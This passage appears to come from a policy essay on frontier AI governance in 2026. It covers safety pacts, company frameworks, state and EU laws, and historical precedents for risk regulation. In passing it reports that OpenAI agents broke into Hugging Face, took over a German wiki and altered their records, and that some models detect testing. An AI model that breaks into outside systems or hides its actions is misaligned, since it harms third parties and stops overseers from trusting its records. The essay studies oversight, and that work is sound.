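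On 4 September, three state legislators from California, New York and Illinois who had worked on AI safety laws asked the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). About a week later, Amodei published an essay calling for a deliberate slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and xAI and leaders at Google agreed within 24 hours (Martin, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

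ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out Amodei's plan. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. They would also agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from democratic governments. He then listed possible agreements with authoritarian governments in order of difficulty:

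- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- tests of new models before release, perhaps through a global standards body
- a speed limit on models that can build improved versions of themselves

Amodei committed Anthropic to the outside evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this a "great idea" and said his company would do the same. He said developers did not need to wait for a law or for an exemption from the antitrust rules that restrict agreements between competitors.

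Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off if both slowed down but fears the other will take advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars. OpenAI said it would delay its sale because of safety concerns. Shares in AI companies fell after the September announcements, so a serious slowdown would be expensive for investors too.

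The agreement has produced few visible limits so far. President Trump opposed a coordinated slowdown. At the end of September, executives of leading AI companies met him in Washington and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

Developers continued to release new models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That month Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record on the index and beaten the earlier trend. Developers had probably started work on these models before September, so the releases do not show that the calls for restraint were insincere. A slowdown would appear first in training that the public cannot see, which is one reason the promised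 access for evaluators matters.

### Company safety frameworks

The companies' main form of self-governance is the safety framework, a published document that lists dangerous abilities, explains how the company tests for them and sets precautions for each. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an early example published in 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Level 1 models posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, and level 2 models showed early signs of dangerous abilities. Level 3 models substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse and required stronger protection against theft and abuse. In May 2025 Anthropic applied level 3 precautions to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

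The comparison with biosafety is imperfect. A laboratory that orders a known virus can look up which precautions it needs, but a developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do. At OpenAI, that testing led to the break-in. NIH could also withdraw money from laboratories that ignored its containment levels, whereas Anthropic wrote its own levels and can revise them.

OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds. A model with "High" ability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. Astra's rating therefore affected OpenAI's internal use of the model as well as its release.

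The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause at certain danger points (KQED). A company can reasonably argue that pausing alone would only help a less careful competitor, but this also means that a voluntary promise to pause is likely to fail when keeping it would hurt the company most.

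The best outside evidence about one company's self-governance is METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

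If METR is right about why the risk was low, Anthropic cannot assume that it will also be low for more capable models. The review also shows the value of letting outsiders see confidential material, since people who read only the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

### Rules with legal force

Laws in California, New York and the European Union turn parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. These laws define the most capable models partly by the number of calculations used in training, because a regulator can apply that measure before anyone knows exactly what a model can do.

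| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than 10²⁶ training operations; the fullest duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year | Largely the same as California | More than 10²⁵ training operations, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; between 2 and 15 days under a voluntary code |
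| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of some models before release. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Eight of California's members of Congress had also intervened in the state debate, an unusual step, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

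Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standard for these frameworks. Developers only have to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A company with a vague framework therefore faces less legal risk than one that makes precise promises. This issue arose in practice in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating (Fortune (2026)).

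New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill than California's. It would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The amended version dropped that ban and copied much of California's text, but it kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois followed with its own frontier law, SB 315, in 2026. According to The Next Web, OpenAI supported the New York and Illinois versions, although they have stronger requirements than California's SB 53.

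### Why nobody had to report the break-in

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that all three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the definition's four parts require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. It applies only if the model does this outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

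On 10 August an official in the California governor's emergency office, which receives the reports, told a hearing that the OpenAI break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits its wording better. On their reading it does not cover OpenAI's test, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment and did not set out to provoke an attack on a real company.

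When they wrote in July, they were also unsure whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR and Redwood answered much of that question two weeks after the hearing by describing how the agents had altered their records. The condition about catastrophe is still difficult to meet, because the break-in caused limited damage and no injuries. But OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that models could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed. There is therefore a respectable legal argument both for requiring a report and for not requiring one.

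Arnold and Llerena criticize these laws because a company has to decide whether a model deceived anyone or whether the danger has grown before it knows whether to send a report. Officials often need the report to find that out. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if nobody has been hurt. Because the existing reports need little more than a date and a short summary, a wider duty would add little work for companies.

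A company that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to look, so Arnold and Llerena also propose minimum requirements for risk assessments and would let companies submit some reports anonymously or in combined form. They accept that companies busy containing an incident should be able to send a brief notice first and the details later.

Under SB 53, large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. But these summaries may not cover accidents that happen after the assessment. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The exemption protects trade secrets and details that attackers could use, but it also means that Hugging Face might have learned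 nothing from a report that OpenAI sent to the state.

Delangue called on 3 August for a law that would require AI companies to disclose break-ins by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode AI found OpenAI's account of its earlier position "a little funny", but welcomed the request because many policymakers were still surprised to hear that a model could be dangerous before release.

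California's legislative session ended only ten days after OpenAI made the request. The governor did sign two other bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a state framework for AI auditors and independent verification organisations. WilmerHale counts California as the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia. In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (*Trust but Verify*, 2026) still listed the reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to improve. They defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. That defence depends heavily on the reporting system, which produced no mandatory report in its first big test.

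### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Companies whose models create systemic risk must test the models and protect them from theft, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies less reluctant to file one.

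European regulators have stronger powers than their American counterparts. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). The Commission has also opened confidential channels for employees to report violations.

The Act leaves a gap for internal use and is a poor fit for accidents during testing, because these duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model it had never released, so the company could argue that the duties did not apply to that model. This argument would not settle every question about the case, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part in the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed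 an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that OpenAI could use the same argument about the agents in the wiki case, although it did file a report on that incident.

### Washington and the state laws

Federal policy has relied mostly on cooperation. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release. Participation is voluntary, Newsday reported. In August the White House discussed its evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies but would not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), so people outside the process cannot check what the tests cover. A review before public release would also have come too late to help Hugging Face.

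The administration has tried to stop the states from making their own rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

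The sponsors then wrote a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer, including publishing information about models, planning how to manage risk, reporting incidents and undergoing independent audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, preferred this bill to the June draft because it would override fewer state laws and had strong audit provisions (Capitol Releases).

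Audits would address the main weakness of SB 53, which lets a company set its own standards and relies largely on the company's own account of how well it meets them. OpenAI announced in September that it supported parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the company's first endorsement of a federal requirement for outside assessment.

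There is a good case for one national law, because a model trained in California can be used or cause damage anywhere, and companies would otherwise have to follow several sets of rules. Arnold and Llerena add that states often lack the expertise to deal with national security threats. But the state laws are the main American rules written specifically for frontier developers, so overriding them before Congress passes equally strong rules would reduce oversight. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, has pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

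The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its new session begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, expects a national law in early 2027 and wants it to include a way to pause development.

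The Federal Trade Commission can act without a new law because it already has power over unfair and deceptive business practices. It used that power against the makers of Radithor in 1931. In October 2026 it confirmed it had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly including records of safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

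The commission has not announced any finding against either company. If it treats a published safety promise as a statement to customers, breaking the promise could become costly even where no AI law applies. That could make companies more careful to keep their promises, but their lawyers could also advise them to publish fewer.

### The Manchester Compact

National rules also cannot bind foreign developers that never do business in the country. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses.

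No government has yet accepted duties under the proposed compact. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). A G20 agreement would include both the United States and China, whose competition is one of the main reasons companies give for not slowing down. While Britain waits for that agreement, its institute can test the most capable models, but no dedicated law requires their developers to act on the results.

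## Which triggers brought oversight, and which are present in frontier AI

Harm to outsiders does not seem to be the main trigger for oversight. Dial painters had been dying of radium poisoning for almost two decades before a federal committee set a limit on the radium allowed in a worker's body, whereas frontier AI developers came under special laws before any of their models had caused a known disaster.

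In the table below, "outsiders" includes workers and subjects who did not know about the danger.

| Case | Who else was exposed | Did they consent? | Known harm to outsiders before the rules? | Could anyone undo the harm? | Main rules and their force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-experimenting doctors | Recruits, families, neighbours | Some recruits did; neighbours did not | Yes, mostly in other research on people | Not deaths | Congress and federal agencies; compulsory for federally funded research |
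| Home gene therapy | Buyers, followers, possibly their contacts | Buyers did, with little information | None known | Perhaps not | FDA, under existing drug law; binding on suppliers |
| X-rays and radium | Patients, dial painters, customers | Rarely with the facts | Yes | Rarely | Professional committees; advice first, law much later |
| Nuclear weapons research | Guards, hospital patients, islanders, fishermen, then everyone | No | Yes | No | Federal limits on public exposure; a treaty binding those who signed |
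| Smallpox laboratories | Colleagues, hospital visitors, relatives | No | Yes | Not deaths, though doctors stopped the outbreaks | British government; voluntary approval, then compulsory notification |
| Recombinant DNA | Technicians, neighbours, potentially everyone | Only through local politics | None known | Not if an organism spread | NIH funding conditions; binding local laws |
| Enhanced pathogens | Potentially everyone | No | None known from an enhanced virus | Not a pandemic | Conditions on US federal money |
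| Frontier AI | Users, hacked companies, potentially everyone | Users did in part | No disaster | Not if others copy data or a model | State and EU laws; binding, but companies write much of the detail |

A trigger is sufficient if outside rules always follow it, and necessary if they never come without it. One counterexample refutes either claim.

### Harm to outsiders

Harm to outsiders is neither sufficient nor necessary to bring oversight. The smallpox outbreak of 1966 probably began in the Birmingham laboratory and infected 73 people, but no rules followed. Recombinant DNA research came under rules ten years later, though it had infected no one.

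Injuries and deaths can make rules harder to resist. British officials had expected since the mid-1970s to get legal powers over dangerous pathogens, but they got them only after Janet Parker died. The cases only partly support the idea that rules are stricter when they follow injuries. Congress passed no law on recombinant DNA while the research had hurt nobody. But years of X-ray injuries led mainly to advice that operators could ignore, and California and the European Union passed binding AI laws before any disaster.

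Who the victims were also mattered. Castle Bravo injured many more Marshall Islanders than Japanese fishermen, but the fishermen's illness did more to turn world opinion against weapons tests.

### Lack of consent

The plutonium injections caused no public reaction for decades because they were kept secret, so lack of consent isn't enough to bring oversight. It isn't necessary either, since many ethics committees review researchers who want to experiment only on themselves.

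Consent better explains how strict the rules are. US law allows a trained and paid radiation worker 50 times the dose it allows a member of the public. Regulators have likewise mostly left alone people who inject themselves with gene therapy at home, but have warned the companies that supply them.

### Irreversibility and scale

Irreversibility and scale, even together, do not always bring oversight. No outside body reviewed the calculation of whether the atmosphere would catch fire in 1945, although such a fire would have killed everyone. Oversight can also occur when neither is present. A university committee held up Morris's study, in which a healthy professor planned to drink alcohol, for more than a term.

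Both do seem to bring rules earlier. Recombinant DNA and enhanced flu came under rules before they had any known victims, and in both cases people feared an organism that could keep spreading after one escape. An X-ray burn cannot spread to other people, and decades passed before the law set limits. Home gene therapy fits this pattern less well, because the FDA acted early on a risk that mostly fell on the user.

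*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) illustrates why these two features matter more in combination. Suppose a modified organism escapes about once a month, and better precautions halve the rate. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the problem, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay the end by about a month. Precautions against that kind of harm have to make failure extremely unlikely, because nobody gets a chance to learn from it.

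Psychologists have also studied why people fear some risks more than the expected deaths would suggest. Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had students, members of civic groups and experts rate thirty activities and technologies. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of almost every scale. People thought its risks were involuntary, unfamiliar, hard to control and potentially catastrophic.

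Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed these ratings. Expected deaths, catastrophic potential and effects on future generations all affected how risky people thought something was. So did the benefits people saw for themselves, which means the ratings partly reflected harm minus benefit. Kasperson et al. (1988) add that the public's response depends on how familiar a hazard is and whether people can influence it themselves.

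These findings help explain why fallout angered people in the 1950s much more than medical X-rays did. But the ratings measure opinion, which a legislature can ignore for a long time.

### Visible accidents

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to *Thomas A. Birkland*, a Scholars Strategy Network summary of his research, more news coverage and greater damage were associated with more attention to the problems a disaster revealed.

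Attention often fails to produce a new policy. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on Birkland's work identifies only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that changed state policy as much as events such as the Northridge earthquake of 1994. Laboratory accidents don't always bring regulation either. Louis Slotin's death led Los Alamos to change its own methods, but no regulator stepped in. Recombinant DNA research, by contrast, had rules before any accident. A visible accident has often helped bring oversight, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

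*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes focusing events as opening a "window of opportunity" for policy changes. It helps if somebody has already proposed a change, as the British working party on dangerous pathogens had done before Parker fell ill. Birkland's second book on the subject, *Lessons of Disaster*, adds that governments learn from experience built up over several disasters. British smallpox policy fits this well, since the 1973 outbreak led to voluntary approval and the 1978 outbreak to compulsory notification.

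An accident can also lead to a rule about a different risk. The CDC's mistakes with anthrax and ordinary bird flu in 2014 led to a pause in funding for research that enhances viruses, which would have prevented neither mistake. In a related case, Birkland found that by the time Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the United States had let its ability to manage natural disasters decline because it had concentrated so heavily on terrorism since September 2001.

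### Loss of trust in self-governance

It is hard to test whether distrust led to oversight, because the best evidence of distrust is often the new rule itself. Cambridge has independent evidence, since the mayor had been fighting Harvard for years before the council voted on recombinant DNA. Elsewhere, oversight began with considerable trust in researchers. NIH adopted rules that biologists had largely written, and Britain's advisory group on dangerous pathogens included Henry Bedson.

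Distrust does not always lead to rules either. The 1977 breach of the NIH guidelines in San Francisco gave Congress a reason to doubt the scientists, but it passed no law.

Self-governance may create distrust later. Roy Curtiss, a biologist who attended Asilomar, told Greenfieldboyce (2025) that the scientists there "were essentially evaluating their own work". The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* argues that this approach protected scientists' freedom at first but eventually made people more suspicious. Civil society groups' challenge to the 2025 anniversary meeting is some evidence for this, although the groups might have distrusted the industry anyway.

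### Existing powers

None of the six triggers is necessary or sufficient for oversight. How quickly a response comes seems to depend at least as much on whether some authority already has the power to act. NIH could adopt the Asilomar recommendations the day after the meeting because it paid for the research. The FDA warned suppliers of home gene therapy within weeks of the first widely watched injections because it already regulated drugs. New Jersey's compensation law did not cover radium poisoning, so the dial painters had to sue.

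Grace also thinks the funders' cooperation was probably important at Asilomar. But the 1974 pause had no such backing, and scientists observed it anyway.

### The triggers in frontier AI

| Trigger | Evidence by December 2026 | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and took over a German wiki | No known injuries |
| Lack of consent | Neither organisation had agreed to take part in a test | Users accept some risks from public products |
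| Irreversibility | Nobody can reliably recall a model or private data after others have copied it | Hugging Face stopped the attack and found no tampering with its public models |
| Scale | Some developers and their staff warn of a worldwide catastrophe | These are forecasts |
| Visible accident | The Hugging Face break-in was international news | The damage was small |
| Loss of trust | More than 1,100 AI company employees asked for ways to slow the work | The White House still favours self-governance |

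All six triggers are present in frontier AI to some extent. Lack of consent is the clearest, because Hugging Face had no part in the test and could not have refused. Scale is the most important and the least certain. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Dario Amodei warned that rogue agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six months (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

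These warnings deserve weight because they come from people who know the technology well. But leading molecular biologists, who also knew their field well, overestimated the danger in 1974.

The distrust is unusual because much of it comes from inside the companies. The employees who signed the July letter worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

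The break-in has had much the effect that Birkland's research would suggest. Martin thinks public opinion changed because of the break-in and an Anthropic report on users who had tried to get help with research relevant to biological weapons. In September, members of Congress begged House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session so that they could act on AI. Congress has still not passed a law written specifically for frontier developers.

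AI also has several of the qualities that made people fear nuclear power. It is unfamiliar, it might be hard to control, and people who never use it could still suffer from an accident. Gregory and Mendelsohn's result suggests that everyday benefits will make users less worried. Martin suspects that users are becoming more worried, because they can see for themselves how powerful AI has become. Both effects could be real and may differ from person to person.

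No American official has to approve a frontier model before a company releases it. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, has called AI the only American industry "less regulated than sandwiches", as Democracy Now! reminded him in July 2026. The comparison is fair on approval, but it overlooks California's law, which was already in force.

### Do developers earn the right by sharing the risk?

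If AI killed everyone, its developers would die too, but that does not show that they will judge the danger carefully or that they are entitled to take the risk. Article 5 of the Nuremberg Code did make an exception for doctors who shared the risk by joining their own dangerous experiments. Annas thinks that exception was never persuasive, and questions whether a doctor's willingness to risk his own life can justify risking other people's.

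Other people gain little protection when those who create a danger also face it. In a hypothetical case, the head of an AI company believes that a new model has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of making the company's owners enormously rich. Some people would take that bet with their own lives. Among about 8 billion people, a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths. But the executive's own chance of dying would still be 1% if nobody else were at risk, so self-interest gives the executive no extra reason to protect everyone else.

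The rewards also differ. Katja Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while investors and researchers may care a great deal. She compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross safely by walking carefully, but one person might sprint because he thinks Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully than he would.

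People who believe they are more careful than others may be mistaken. In her study of Asilomar, Grace reports that Paul Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer, another of its organisers, all noticed that scientists called their own experiments safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, who first objected to Berg's tumour-virus experiment, said he would probably have rationalised his worries away if his own work had been at stake.

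Developers may share none of the danger from smaller accidents. The Hugging Face break-in exposed some of Hugging Face's private data but did not affect OpenAI's customers. The argument that developers share the risk applies only to the worst outcomes, and even there it shows at most that developers are sincere.

### Can users or the public consent?

People who use a chatbot have agreed to the company's terms and can stop using it, so they have reasonably consented to the risk of getting a wrong answer or having a private conversation stored. They haven't consented to what the company does with unreleased models, which most users know nothing about. Their agreement also doesn't cover people who have never used AI, because people can waive only their own rights.

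Steel's argument that the public consents through its laws is stronger. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, and the US Senate voted 99–1 against blocking state AI regulation. Voters have therefore had some say, but their consent is incomplete because these laws let developers choose most of their own safety standards, and people in other countries had no vote on them.

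Some people have publicly refused. In October 2025, Nobel laureates and celebrities called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI better than people at essentially everything, until experts agree that it can be developed safely (The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, 2025). The signatories don't represent everyone, but their petition makes it harder for developers to assume that the public has silently agreed.

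Developers could also argue that AI is part of a fair system in which people share both risks and benefits. This argument fits AI better than research on dangerous viruses, because AI users benefit every day, while many people near a virus laboratory never knowingly gain anything from it. But those benefits justify today's products more easily than they justify training the next model as fast as possible.

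### The 1974 pause and the 2026 calls

In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Fountain (2026) asks whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example. The report describes a slowdown as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. The biologists had a similar problem, but they paused even though anyone who ignored the pause could have published first.

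Grace attributes this partly to informal pressure in a small field whose most respected members had signed the letter. The signatories also limited the list of experiments, partly so that other scientists would be more likely to comply.

In 2015, Grace saw two main differences between Asilomar and AI. Few leading AI researchers were campaigning for safety, and most of the work concerned dangers at least fifteen years away, whereas the biologists feared experiments they could already do. Both differences have largely disappeared. The heads of the leading companies now call for restraint, and their companies' AI agents have broken into other organisations.

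Other differences are still large:

| | 1974 pause | 2026 calls to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| What people were asked to stop | Two types of experiment | No specified training run |
| Duration | Until a meeting within months | Open-ended |
| Immediate effect | Everyone stopped | Companies have continued to release new models |
| Main paymaster | Mostly public funders | Private investors |
| Official response | NIH adopted the scientists' rules | President Trump opposed a coordinated slowdown |

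Money probably matters most. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) links roughly 40% of the stock market to AI, and Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output next year. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, doubted that scientists could repeat Asilomar under today's commercial pressure.

Businesses sometimes accept safety rules willingly. Grace found that biotechnology companies followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities, although nobody could make them. They had more money to spend on safety and good reasons to comply. But the guidelines let them carry on working, whereas a slowdown would mean giving up some of their progress, so their example is more encouraging for containment rules than for a pause.

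In March 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an earlier letter, organised by Tegmark, asking companies to stop developing models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No company stopped. Tegmark told The Guardian that many executives privately wanted a pause but felt trapped by competition. Executives publicly support the 2026 appeals, which suggests that their reluctance to sign was not the only obstacle to a pause.

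David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that refusing would show they were making "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning that they wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. This is a fair but incomplete test of a company's sincerity, because a company can honestly want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Fortune (2026) reports that AI companies want neutral, government-backed rules so that each can verify what the others are doing.

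Embedded evaluators would be a better test because a company can admit them without falling behind. Amodei and Sam Altman both promised to admit them, and outsiders can check whether they have.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that somewhat resemble AI. In one, Leo Szilard and other physicists tried in 1939 to keep research on nuclear fission secret. Self-governance seemed more likely where respected scientists supported it, the field was small, the danger was obvious and the government looked ready to step in. Support from gatekeepers such as journals also helped.

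By that list, AI has prominent scientists and an obvious danger. Only a few companies train the most capable models, but they employ thousands of people, and no equivalent of a journal can refuse their work. The threat of government action is also mixed. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to make the most advanced AI illegal, while the president favours self-governance. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports similarly mixed reactions among policymakers around the world. In 1975, by contrast, the lawyers' warnings about liability frightened the biologists.

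### Calculating the chance of losing control

Tegmark and three of his students at MIT have proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. They named it after Arthur Compton of the atomic bomb project. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gives Compton's estimate for igniting the atmosphere as slightly less than one in three million. In Pearl Buck's account it was about three in a million, nine times as high.

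A model that exposed all 8 billion people alive today to a three-in-a-million risk of death would cause 24,000 expected deaths. A government might reasonably want a say before a company accepted that risk on everyone's behalf.

Nobody yet knows how to calculate such a number for AI. The physicists who assessed the ignition risk had a physical equation and could choose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, but no comparable equation predicts how a new model will behave. In the dispute over enhanced flu, which is a closer parallel, two serious estimates of the same kind of risk differed by a factor of 40 million.

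Testing alone cannot fill the gap. A company would need about a million trials without a loss of control to support a risk estimate of three in a million, by the same statistical rule that applies to laboratories with no recorded infections. The trials would also have to closely resemble real use, and some models detect when people are testing them.

The proposal is still useful if it is meant to expose assumptions. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate was rough, but critics could identify the numbers they disputed. An AI company could similarly publish its estimates of how often a model attempts something dangerous, how often monitoring misses it and how often containment then fails. Outsiders could check some of those figures, but the final probability combined from them would deserve much less confidence.

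Writing for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, its director Jason Matheny used the bomb project to argue that people should assess such risks before a test rather than after. His advice is sound, but his history is partly wrong, since Hans Bethe and others had examined whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere before the first explosion. The project's failing was instead that nobody independent checked their answer.

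### Objections to applying the precedents

AI has caused no disaster on the scale of the historical harms, which weakens any argument that treats AI like radium in 1925. The closer precedent is recombinant DNA, where scientists accepted rules because of a possible danger. The evidence about AI is already stronger in one respect, because agents have escaped containment and harmed outsiders, whereas nobody in 1974 could point to a modified organism that had hurt anyone. This evidence does not show that a catastrophe is likely. Singer and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench bad policies if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. They support reporting and verification first, which would produce better evidence for stricter rules if those prove necessary.

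*Grant conditions don't bind privately funded developers.* This rules out the method that worked best for recombinant DNA, but not the others. Cambridge's ordinance covered companies as well as universities, the FDA regulates suppliers however they raise their money, and the EU can fine any company that sells a model there. Frontier developers should also be easier to find than home biohackers, since training the largest models takes enormous data centres.

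*Software can be copied.* A government can lock up a virus sample but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The FDA had a similar problem with the RaDVaC vaccine, because its recipe had been published. Copying makes rules that apply after release much weaker, which is a reason to concentrate on security and testing beforehand. It also means rules on a few large companies will not be enough if less careful groups can soon build similar models.

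*Competitors and rival states will not wait.* Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote that any slowdown in democracies would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have", because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise overtake them. By contrast, OpenAI's Alex Zhao, who signed the July letter, took the Manhattan Project as a lesson that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

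The 1963 test ban shows that rivals can agree on limits even when they distrust each other, although France and China stayed out. Other countries could detect the radioactive dust from atmospheric tests. A training run leaves no such trace, so an AI treaty would need more intrusive checks. But most of the rules in the other seven cases let research continue and required containment, training, inspection or reports. OpenAI could have monitored its agents more closely in July without giving China a meaningful lead.

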